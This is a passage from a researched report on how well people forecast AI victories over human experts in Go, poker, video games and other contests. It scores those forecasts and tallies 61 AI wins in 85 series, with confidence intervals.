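- **People:** DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program at the time.
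- **Data:** AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, which may have given it an advantage.

Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. By the Elo formula, an 800-point lead gives an expected score of 99%, so the same program could play at an amateur or a professional level depending on its hardware. Brundage also noted that other Go programs were improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan.

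The argument about hardware and people is convincing. It may also explain why the year was so hard to forecast, since the date depended partly on when a rich company would take an interest. Levy blamed his own error on this, and Brundage mentions that game-AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

The argument about data looks weaker now, because AlphaGo Zero later became much stronger without learning from any human games. Hardware during play can't explain all of AlphaGo's strength either. According to Silver and colleagues, its networks played about as well as the best earlier programs without searching ahead.

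Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, three researchers on AI risk, published a discussion of the same question in 2021. Christiano argued that the win was close to the trend. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones higher, and he attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. That is about one stone a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years was a huge leap. He suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points. He added that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

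But Christiano agreed that DeepMind's later progress was well ahead of the trend. He estimated that its strongest program was 3,200 Elo points above the best of 2012. (He called it AlphaZero, but the paper he linked to is about AlphaGo Zero.) At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind about 11 years ahead. Extra hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate large gaps. His final guess was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead.

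I think Christiano is right about both periods. Someone who carefully extrapolated the trend in 2012 would have got the date of the first win about right but badly underestimated how far ahead of humans the programs would be by the end of 2017.

Brundage suggested that human players occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill, since a change in hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Go's history supports this only for strong players. AI Impacts estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, but the last part, from Zen's 6 dan to the win over Ke Jie, took only about five.

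### Forecasting AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

On 22 December 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an AI would beat a professional Go player in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) says the forecast was 30% before the Fan Hui match and 90% afterwards. The match had already taken place in October, so the forecast moved because of DeepMind's announcement in January. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) lists 131 forecasters and a final forecast of 90%.

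The 30% forecast was less pessimistic than it sounds. If the chance of a first win is 30% every year, a win within two years is more likely than not, because the chance of no win in that time is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An even chance of a win taking more than ten years implies a yearly chance of only about 7%. Metaculus users therefore seem to have expected a win much sooner than Coulom or Bostrom did.

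After the announcement, most people who knew Go expected Lee Sedol to win. Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, reports that Lee Sedol predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought AlphaGo hadn't had enough time to improve since October, though he was less sure about a match a year or two later. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Fotland and Schaeffer also predicted that Lee Sedol would win.

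In a poll on a Go players' forum, 71% of 113 votes were for Lee, 20% were for AlphaGo and 9% were for "too close to call". Lee's share was probably even higher before the match. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, congratulated seven people after the match for predicting AlphaGo's 4–1 win, but the poll now has 12 votes for that score, so some people may have voted after the match.

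General forecasters did better than the Go players. On 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, but that question closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won two games.

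Brundage also leaned towards AlphaGo. He plotted its Elo rating against the number of graphics chips, then extended the line to allow for about five minutes of thinking per move instead of two seconds. This gave a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level, without counting any improvements to the program since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance".

### Did superforecasters say 20%?

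In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee. Another forum user cited the figures of 65% and 64% and called the statement false. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on those two sites and that he had meant superforecasters specifically. He linked to a Good Judgment Open thread as an example.

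In that thread, a superforecaster started at 10% and later dropped to 5%. He argued that Lee was far stronger than Fan Hui, and that five or six months was too short to close the gap. He noted that chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. He was very confident, but admitted that his recent forecasts had been awful.

Another user asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March and offer a $1 million prize if it had only a 5% chance of winning. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to "read too much into the DeepMind team's actions". That was a mistake, because DeepMind, unlike him, knew how much AlphaGo had improved. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* noted just before the match that only DeepMind could test the current version, so its optimistic forecast might be reliable.

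The thread shows that at least one superforecaster was far below 20%, but it doesn't show the average superforecaster forecast. On Metaculus, a fairly large group of users chose about 20%, though more than 80% gave higher forecasts. Yudkowsky may have remembered some individual forecasts correctly, but AlphaGo was the favourite in the public averages.

A developer's decision to challenge human experts is useful evidence that its program will win, but not proof. Carnegie Mellon arranged Claudico's match in 2015 and lost it, and OpenAI took its Dota 2 program to The International in 2018 and lost both games.

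### Scoring the match forecasts

The Brier score is one way to compare forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. AlphaGo beat Lee, so a forecast that gave it a 65% chance scored (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12 on that match. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

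| Event | Source | Chance given to event | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Good Judgment Open | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Metaculus | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | One superforecaster | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| AlphaGo wins the last three games against Lee | Metaculus | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| Libratus beats four professionals | Betting odds | 17–20% | Yes | 0.64–0.69 |
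| No human beats AlphaGo in 2017 | Metaculus | 99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| AlphaGo beats a team of five professionals | Metaculus | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |

Metaculus users' forecasts changed sharply once the match began. If every game is independent and equally hard, a 64% chance of winning a best-of-five match means about a 58% chance in each game. After two games, the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at 25%, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance in each game. Lee then won the fourth game, though one such result doesn't show that the 25% forecast was bad.

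Outcomes in 2017 were easier to forecast. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) opened on 8 January, a few days after the Master account had won 60 straight games. In May, the 17 people who answered Metaculus' *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017) gave the humans a 15% chance of winning.

The average score for the four Metaculus forecasts in the table is 0.18, a little better than the score for always answering 50%. Four questions about the same program are too few to say much about the site's accuracy. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which covers 259 questions, finds weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected more AI progress than occurred. The late forecasts for Go therefore don't show that forecasters usually underestimate AI.

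### Poker, video games and dogfights

The betting market on Libratus did much worse than the crowd forecasts for AlphaGo. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against the program as play began in January 2017. Odds of 4-to-1 imply a 1 / (4 + 1) = 20% chance of winning, and 5-to-1 implies about 17%. The bettors' estimate was probably slightly lower, because bookmakers build in a profit.

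Bettors may have relied too heavily on Claudico's defeat 20 months earlier, although Spice described Libratus as two generations ahead of Claudico. Lee Sedol and the superforecaster made a similar mistake by judging AlphaGo mainly on its October games. In both cases the most recent public result was a poor guide because the developers had kept improving their programs in private.

There are few comparable forecasts for Dota 2 or StarCraft. OpenAI said it hoped to beat top professionals in August 2018 but gave no probability, so its forecast can't be scored. Outsiders couldn't forecast AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 because DeepMind didn't announce the matches until they were over.

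The best-known forecast for air combat concerned a live dogfight between a human pilot and an AI-controlled aircraft, which the US Air Force was planning in 2020 for July 2021. Niles (2020), in *Mock Dogfight Pits Human Vs. Machine*, reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, favoured the human. The match didn't take place on schedule, and the dogfights of 2023 didn't show whether he was right because no winner was published.

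Delays like this matter for any forecast with a deadline. If the AI had a 40% chance of winning and the fight had a 50% chance of happening on time, the chance of an AI win by the end of July 2021 was 20%.

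## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its game forecasts

Most of the recorded forecasts for Go were chance public remarks. In May and June 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed AI researchers more systematically. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21%) replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, so the answers come from a slightly less experienced group.

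Seven of the survey's 32 narrow tasks involved playing games. Each researcher saw four tasks chosen at random, so each game got between 24 and 44 answers. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

In the survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This makes the forecasts harder to check, because a task can be feasible without anyone attempting it. A task also becomes feasible before a lab announces success. If the announcement comes in July 2019, the task was already feasible in the second half of 2018, because a lab completed it within a year of then.

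AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers. The last column of the table gives the 50% estimates from the published paper, which combines both groups.

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Other group's chance within 10 years | Years to 50% in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% | 3 |
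| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% | 6 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-like practice | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Match a novice at any new game within 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25% | 12.4 |

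The forecasts depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked to name a year gave poker a 90% chance of being feasible within five and a half years, but those asked to name a probability gave it only 70% within ten. The gap was largest for Go. The median forecast from those naming a year was even odds within eight and a half years, while the median from those naming a probability was a 10% chance within ten.

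### Why the published medians differ

AI Impacts lists the median answer to each question, which is the simplest summary. For the paper, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability that person assigned rises over time. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The two methods can disagree even when everyone answers the same question. Suppose three researchers' forecasts reach a 50% chance at 3, 5 and 40 years. The median is 5 years. If their curves give 80%, 50% and 2% at 5 years, the average is 44%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% somewhat later. The paper's figures also include the group that gave probabilities, which explains most of the difference for Go.

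Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers with a third method. They described each person's forecast curve with two numbers, then built a typical curve from the median of each number. For Atari, this curve reached 50% in late 2033, compared with mid-2026 for the median answer and early 2025 for the averaged curves. DeepMind published Agent57 in March 2020, so the researchers' forecast was about 13, 6 or 5 years too late, depending on the method used to combine the same 38 answers.

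### Which tasks has AI done?

The poker forecast is the easiest to settle. The median forecast gave even odds by mid-2019, and Brown and Sandholm published Pluribus that July. Pluribus never entered a tournament, where the forced bets rise and players who run out of chips are eliminated. But the task was to play "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker, and a program that makes a profit against elite professionals probably does, since players who weren't the best in the field have always been able to win it.

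For Atari, a program had to outperform professional game testers "on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Grace compared Agent57 with this wording in 2020. The human scores for at least 49 of its 57 games came from a professional tester, though not a top-level player. As far as she could tell, the program used no game-specific knowledge. The difficulty was the word "all", because the Atari 2600 has hundreds of games.

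Grace argued that the 57 games were a fair sample. The researchers who assembled most of the set had drawn 50 games at random from 123 that met a few basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode. If six of the 123 had been too hard for AI, a random draw of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. But developers then spent eight years improving their programs on these particular games, which weakens the argument. Grace doubted that the other games would need more than another year of work, and concluded that the task was more likely feasible than not.

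Zhang and colleagues also count the Atari task as achieved. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, does not, and neither does *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that scored the same list. Grace's reading fits the survey better, because Levermore asked whether a lab had publicly done each task, which is a stricter test than the survey's test of whether a lab could have done it within a year.

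The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar met neither condition. It had beaten two professionals but not clearly the best players, and it received lists of units instead of video. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe AlphaStar as using video input, but they also count the task as unmet. Levermore originally counted it as achieved and changed this two days after publishing.

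The task was still arguably feasible by 2021, the even-odds date. A lab could have added a network to read the screen, and the question set no limit on how fast the program could act. With unlimited speed, AlphaStar might well have beaten anyone. DeepMind limited its speed because a win through speed alone would have been less interesting, but a forecaster in 2016 couldn't have known which rules a lab would choose.

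### Angry Birds

Researchers were most confident about Angry Birds, a game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. They gave a 50% chance of superhuman play by mid-2020 and a 90% chance by mid-2022. An annual AI contest publicly tests this with a "Man vs Machine Challenge" on new levels. Humans were still ahead when Grace checked in April 2020 and when Zhang and colleagues did in 2022, and Levermore counted the task as unmet in February 2023.

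According to Zhang and colleagues, the contest's organisers suspect that the game is harder than it looks because deep learning doesn't suit a task in which the program sees only video of the levels. A program has to predict how a pile of blocks will fall, and each new level has a different pile.

A simpler explanation is that no large company tried. Academic labs, with much less computing power, won the Angry Birds contest in most years. DeepMind spent years on Go and StarCraft, which offered far more prestige. The forecast may even have influenced the effort, since Grace notes that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. If lack of interest is the explanation, the researchers may have been right that the task was feasible, even though their forecast would be badly wrong if scored on results.

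### Games with limited practice

AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey began, so the Go question limited the program to training on no more games than a top player has played. The survey's estimates were about 50,000 games for Lee and perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo, so such a program would have to learn about 2,000 times as much from each game as AlphaGo did.

The question about new games was similarly demanding. A program could train on other games beforehand, but then had to match a human novice at a randomly chosen game after less than ten minutes of play. Levermore and Asterisk count this task and the Go task as unmet, along with beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes. In early 2023 this was hardly a failure of forecasting, because the even-odds dates for Go and new games were still in the future.

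### Scoring all 32 forecasts

Levermore scored the forecasts of the group that had named years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, and "feasible" allowed a lab one year of work, so he used each forecast's probability at five and a half years. He then rounded it down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. For example, they gave all-Atari play a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted it as a 10% forecast. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%.

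He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and that the researchers had expected about 9. His published answers give this calculation:

| Forecast | Tasks | Done | Not done | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

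The Brier score is 6.80 / 32, or about 0.21. Levermore worried that rounding down treated the researchers unfairly, but drawing a straight line between the points they gave, instead of rounding, produces a similar score of 0.22.

A single disputed task can change the score noticeably. Counting Atari as done raises the squared gap for its 10% forecast from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.8 / 32 = 0.025 to the score and brings it to about 0.24. Changing the verdict on StarCraft has no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If AI could also have written a good high-school history essay by then, which Levermore doubted, the researchers' score would rise to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

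Levermore also tested whether the researchers' forecasts were too early or too late overall. He calculates that their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rounding rule to the published medians reproduces his 0.21 for the original dates but gives only about 0.24 and 0.25 for the shifted ones, so he may have handled those differently. The original dates score best in both calculations, though perhaps not by much.

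A score of 0.21 is not impressive in itself. Someone who knew only that AI would do 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored the same. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks gained them no more than a good base rate would have.

One reason is that the researchers misjudged which areas would progress fastest. Levermore found that AI had progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics, and more quickly in text and code. By the straight-line method, the researchers' answers imply that AI should have done about 3.3 of the seven game tasks, but it did one, or two counting Atari. They also imply that it should have done 1.5 of the five text and code tasks (answering three kinds of factual question, writing a history essay and writing simple Python programs), and it did four.

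This is a little surprising after AlphaGo, but the comparison partly reflects what labs chose to work on. Language models attracted growing investment after 2019, while DeepMind and OpenAI retired their StarCraft and Dota 2 programs. Several of the game tasks also had unusual conditions, such as very little practice, that a lab did not need to meet to win a match.

The ten-year forecasts from the other half of the researchers came due in mid-2026. If poker and Atari are still the only game tasks that count as feasible, those forecasts score 0.27 across the seven games, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If Angry Birds is also feasible, the score improves to 0.15, because the researchers gave it a 90% chance. It seems quite likely that a leading lab could now build a superhuman Angry Birds player within a year, and the survey's definition of feasible doesn't require anyone to have built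 one.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Miles Brundage, who had leaned towards AlphaGo before the Lee match, avoided some of these problems by forecasting only a year ahead and grading his forecasts afterwards. The table is based on his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). The Atari and Labyrinth scores are percentages of a human tester's score, and Labyrinth is a set of 3D tasks from DeepMind.

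| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Matching a 2016 Atari program with 5% of its data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Over 120% at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Over 120% at Labyrinth | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
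| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A top-three StarCraft program uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Impressive progress in reusing skills on new tasks | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |

Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22, but his formula has 12 terms because it includes a forecast he had decided not to count. The 11 forecasts in the table have an average score of 0.21, the same as the researchers' score in Levermore's analysis.

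He did better on the eight game forecasts (0.18) than on the other three (0.28), a pattern he noticed himself. He had forecast the Atari scores by extending the existing trend on a graph. For speech recognition, he had relied too much on one optimistic expert, and for reusing skills, he had relied too much on how fashionable the subject was. This supports his earlier argument that extending trends generally works better than intuition, but three of the successes are closely related Atari scores.

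Those three forecasts also count as correct only if differences in computing power are ignored. The best median score in 2017, 434%, came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best score with computing power comparable to theirs was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs whom Brundage consulted, thought that all three forecasts would have failed in a like-for-like comparison. Counting them as failures would raise Brundage's score from 0.21 to 0.30.

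Brundage gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, but DeepMind delayed announcing the result, so anyone who judged the forecast on New Year's Day would have wrongly concluded that no AI had done it.

### The same questions in later surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in late 2019, with 296 usable responses. They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", which is much easier to check than when it would be feasible. The new respondents gave the Atari task a 50% chance of being achieved by 2024. Agent57 achieved it only five or six months after they answered, about four years earlier than they had forecast. For Angry Birds, the 50% date moved from 2020 to late 2022, and AI missed both dates.

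Zhang and colleagues' own check of the 2016 forecasts suggests that the surveyed researchers were slightly too optimistic, while Levermore's suggests that they were about right. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the researchers had expected about four tasks to be complete by January 2022, but only poker and Atari were. The difference isn't statistically significant. Levermore checked a year later and accepted several language tasks that Zhang and colleagues had left open because they knew of no one who had tested a model against the exact descriptions.

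AI Impacts repeated all 32 questions in 2022 and 2023, including the ones that AI had arguably settled. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task, far more than in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that expected dates moved one year earlier on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

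The seven game forecasts moved by a similar amount on average, about ten months earlier. The expected date came forward by 2.4 years for playing any new game, about a year and a half for Go and for beating Atari novices, about a year for poker, about five months for StarCraft and for all-Atari play, and about three months for Angry Birds. None of the seven changes was statistically significant. Oddly, the Atari forecast still moved three years after Agent57. Researchers who thought AI had already done the task should have answered zero years in both surveys, so many respondents either hadn't heard of Agent57 or, like Levermore, didn't think it counted.

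## Calculating the win rate and the time to a win

The contests described so far, plus eight less publicised Go series, come to 85 series between AI systems and human experts. AI won 61 of them, or 72%. This is the report's own count, and different counting rules would give a different total.

The extra Go series come from computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and Go programs. All eight were played without a handicap against professionals. The site's latest result is from August 2017, so the count may still be missing later series.

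In the table, a contest is physical (P) if the machine had to move a real object. It is simulated (S) if the machine acted only through data, such as moves, bets, commands or words.

| Date | Contest and AI system | Human level | Setting | Series won by AI | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Arimaa: Sharp | Three top-ranked players | S | 3 of 3 | Little-known game |
| Mar–Apr 2015 | Shogi: five programs | Professionals | S | 2 of 5 | Humans had practised against the programs |
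| Apr–May 2015 | Poker: Claudico | Four leading specialists | S | 0 of 1 | Margin just short of significance |
| Oct 2015 | Go: AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | S | 1 of 1 | Fan won two informal games |
| Mar 2016 | Go: AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, a top player | S | 1 of 1 | Only five games |
| Apr–May 2016 | Shogi: Ponanza | Yamasaki, tournament winner | S | 1 of 1 | Only two games |
| June 2016 | Go: Crazy Stone | Hajin Lee, 3-dan professional | S | 0 of 1 | One online game |
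| Aug 2016 | Hacking: Mayhem | 14 of the best teams | S | 0 of 1 | Software simplified for Mayhem |
| 2016 | Go: Zen | Yongil Ha, 6-dan professional | S | 1 of 1 | One game at 30 seconds a move |
| Nov 2016 | Go: DeepZenGo | Cho Chikun, veteran champion | S | 0 of 1 | Cho was past his peak |
| Nov–Dec 2016 | Poker: DeepStack | 11 professionals | S | 11 of 11 | Not heads-up specialists |
| Jan 2017 | Poker: Libratus | Four specialists | S | 1 of 1 | Polk and Li did not play |
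| Mar 2017 | Go: DeepZenGo | Mi, Park and Iyama, leading professionals | S | 1 of 3 | One game each |
| Mar 2017 | Go: FineArt and DeepZenGo | Ichiriki Ryo, 7-dan professional | S | 2 of 2 | One game each |
| Apr–May 2017 | Shogi: Ponanza | Satō, reigning Meijin | S | 1 of 1 | Only two games |
| May 2017 | Go: AlphaGo | Ke Jie, world number one | S | 1 of 1 | No time to find weaknesses |
| May 2017 | Go: AlphaGo | Team of five professionals | S | 1 of 1 | One game |
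| June 2017 | Go: DeepZenGo | Shin Minjun and Wang Haoyang, professionals | S | 1 of 2 | One game each |
| July 2017 | Go: Zen and CGI | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9-dan professional | S | 2 of 2 | Two games each |
| Aug 2017 | Dota 2, one-on-one: OpenAI's bot | Six current or former professionals | S | 6 of 6 | Bot changed during the week |
| Aug 2017 | Dota 2, one-on-one: 9 August version | SumaiL, rated best by OpenAI | S | 0 of 1 | Result inferred from a short note |
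| Oct 2017 | StarCraft: four programs | Song Byung-gu, professional | S | 0 of 4 | One game each |
| Oct 2017 | Drone racing: JPL | Ken Loo, professional | P | 0 of 1 | Decided on lap times |
| 2017 | Motorcycling: Motobot | Valentino Rossi, seven-time champion | P | 0 of 1 | Decided on lap times |
| Aug 2018 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Team with four former professionals | S | 1 of 1 | Program may have had hidden information |
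| Aug 2018 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Team Secret, leading team | S | 0 of 1 | Private match |
| Aug 2018 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | S | 0 of 2 | Recent change to the courier rule |
| Oct 2018 – Feb 2019 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Three professional teams | S | 3 of 3 | Private matches |
| Dec 2018 | StarCraft II: AlphaStar | TLO and MaNa, professionals | S | 2 of 2 | Bursts of superhuman speed |
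| Jan 2019 | StarCraft II: AlphaStar | MaNa | S | 0 of 1 | One game, with a less-trained version |
| Feb 2019 | Debating: Project Debater | Natarajan, former European champion | S | 0 of 1 | Voting rule favoured Natarajan |
| Apr 2019 | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | S | 1 of 1 | Only 17 of 117 heroes |
| By 2019 | Go: ELF OpenGo | Four of the world's top 30 | S | 4 of 4 | Published by the developer |
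| 2019 | Drone racing: MAVLab | Gabriel Kocher, leading professional | P | 0 of 1 | AI's drone was underpowered |
| 2019 | Honor of Kings, one-on-one: Tencent | Five professionals | S | 5 of 5 | Tencent also publishes the game |
| Aug 2019 | Honor of Kings, five-on-five: Tencent | Professional team | S | 1 of 1 | One exhibition |
| 2019 | Poker: Pluribus | Pool of 13 professionals | S | 1 of 1 | Barely significant |
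| 2019 | Poker: five copies of Pluribus | Elias and Ferguson | S | 2 of 2 | Ferguson's loss was not significant |
| By 2020 | Curling: Curly | Expert South Korean teams | P | 3 of 4 | No sweeping |
| Aug 2020 | Dogfight: Falco | Banger, weapons-course graduate | S | 1 of 1 | Perfect information |
| Aug 2020 | Dogfight: PHANG-MAN | Weapons-course graduate | S | 1 of 1 | Perfect information |
| Total | | | | 61 of 85 | |

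### Borderline cases

Many of these series could reasonably be counted differently. For each one, the last column of the next table shows how the 72% would change if only that series were counted differently.

| Case | Coding and reason | Rate if coded otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shogi, 2015 | Five series, because each game had a different program and professional | 73% as one team defeat |
| Claudico | A defeat, because it finished behind on chips | 73% if left out as a tie |
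| DeepStack | 11 wins, because players knew that luck-adjusted scores would decide the prizes | 68% on raw chips |
| SumaiL against the 9 August bot | A human win, because OpenAI wrote that he "goes 2–1" | 73% as an AI win |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | A win, because nothing shows that its extra observations were hidden from humans | 71% if left out |
| OpenAI Five against OG | A win, because both teams faced the same restrictions | 71% if left out |
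| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Two wins, because it saw only permitted information | 71% if left out |
| PHANG-MAN | A win, because DARPA's programme manager co-wrote the paper reporting it | 71% if left out |
| Mayhem | One defeat, because all 15 teams played in one game | 62% as 14 defeats |
| Project Debater | A defeat, although a contest scored by an audience is barely narrow | 73% if left out |
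| Curly | Four series, because it is unclear which matches were against the same team | 72% as one win |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | Left out, because the sessions had no agreed length | 75% as ten wins |
| Quake III | Left out, because the humans were not ranked professionals | 72% as one win |
| ALPHA, Prophet and Xiao Yi | Left out, because the opponents or the number of fights are unclear | 73% as four wins |
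| Online runs by AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Suphx | Left out, because they were not staged matches | 73% as three wins |
| HanDol | Left out, because of handicaps | 74% as six wins |

The count also leaves out Tencent's 42 team games of Honor of Kings.

HanDol, a Go program from the South Korean company NHN, is the hardest of these to leave out. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) describes its three-game match against Lee in December 2019. Lee won the first game with a two-stone head start and lost the second on even terms. He had two stones again in the third, according to The Korea Times (2021), and lost that too. Counting the match as a win for AI would inflate the rate, even though the handicap only helped Lee. If he had won, his extra stones would have been a good reason not to count it as a defeat for AI, so such matches would be included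 only when AI won. HanDol had also beaten five of South Korea's best players that January, but it is unclear whether those games were even.

A few other Go results from computer-go.info were close to qualifying. Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Zen 3–1 in 2015, and Zen beat Lukas Krämer 3–1 in 2016, but both players were 6-dan amateurs, not professionals, so they don't count. In July 2016 a professional teamed up with a program and lost all three games against other professionals, which is excluded because the team included a human. One event in August 2017 is missing because the listing gives a combined score of 1–1 for two professionals and two programs without showing which program won.

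DeepZenGo's loss to Cho Chikun belongs in the count. The games were even, and each player had two hours (Nihon Ki-in, *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo*, 2016). Lisy writes in *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (2016) that Cho was no longer Japan's best player but still played at a top professional level. DeepZenGo led for most of the first game before making a mistake near the end, so the series was closer than many of AI's wins.

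### From a count to a probability

The raw rate is a poor estimate when there are few cases. AI won both dogfight series, but nobody should conclude that it would win 100% of them. A common correction for s wins in n cases is:

estimate = (s + ½) / (n + 1)

The correction adds half a win and half a loss to the record. For the dogfights, it gives 2.5 / 3, or 83%. With 85 series, it makes almost no difference.

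The half-win and half-loss come from the Jeffreys prior. A prior describes what someone believes before seeing any results. Under this one, any win rate from 0 to 100% is possible, and rates near either end are somewhat more likely than those in the middle. It has only as much weight as one extra case, so the data soon outweigh it.

Combining the same prior with the results produces a curve showing how plausible each win rate is, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the probability. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends this interval, or the similar Wilson interval, for samples of up to 40. The paper also shows that the usual textbook interval is unreliable. With 12 cases and a true win rate of 50%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time.

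For example, AI had won nine of 13 types of contest by the end of 2020. Brown and colleagues' table only lists limits for counts up to half the total, so it's easier to start with the four types AI had not won. The limits for four cases in 13 are 11.4% and 57.7%. Subtracting both from 100% gives a range of 42% to 89% for the share of types AI had won.

| What is counted | AI wins | Raw rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
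|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 61 of 85 | 72% | 72% | 62–80% |
| Systems | 19 of 33 | 58% | 57% | 41–73% |
| Types of contest | 9 of 13 | 69% | 68% | 42–89% |
| Series against the reigning best | 4 of 7 | 57% | 56% | 23–86% |
| The same, under ordinary rules | 3 of 5 | 60% | 58% | 21–91% |
| Simulated series | 58 of 78 | 74% | 74% | 64–83% |
| Physical series | 3 of 7 | 43% | 44% | 14–77% |

### Why the rate by system is lower

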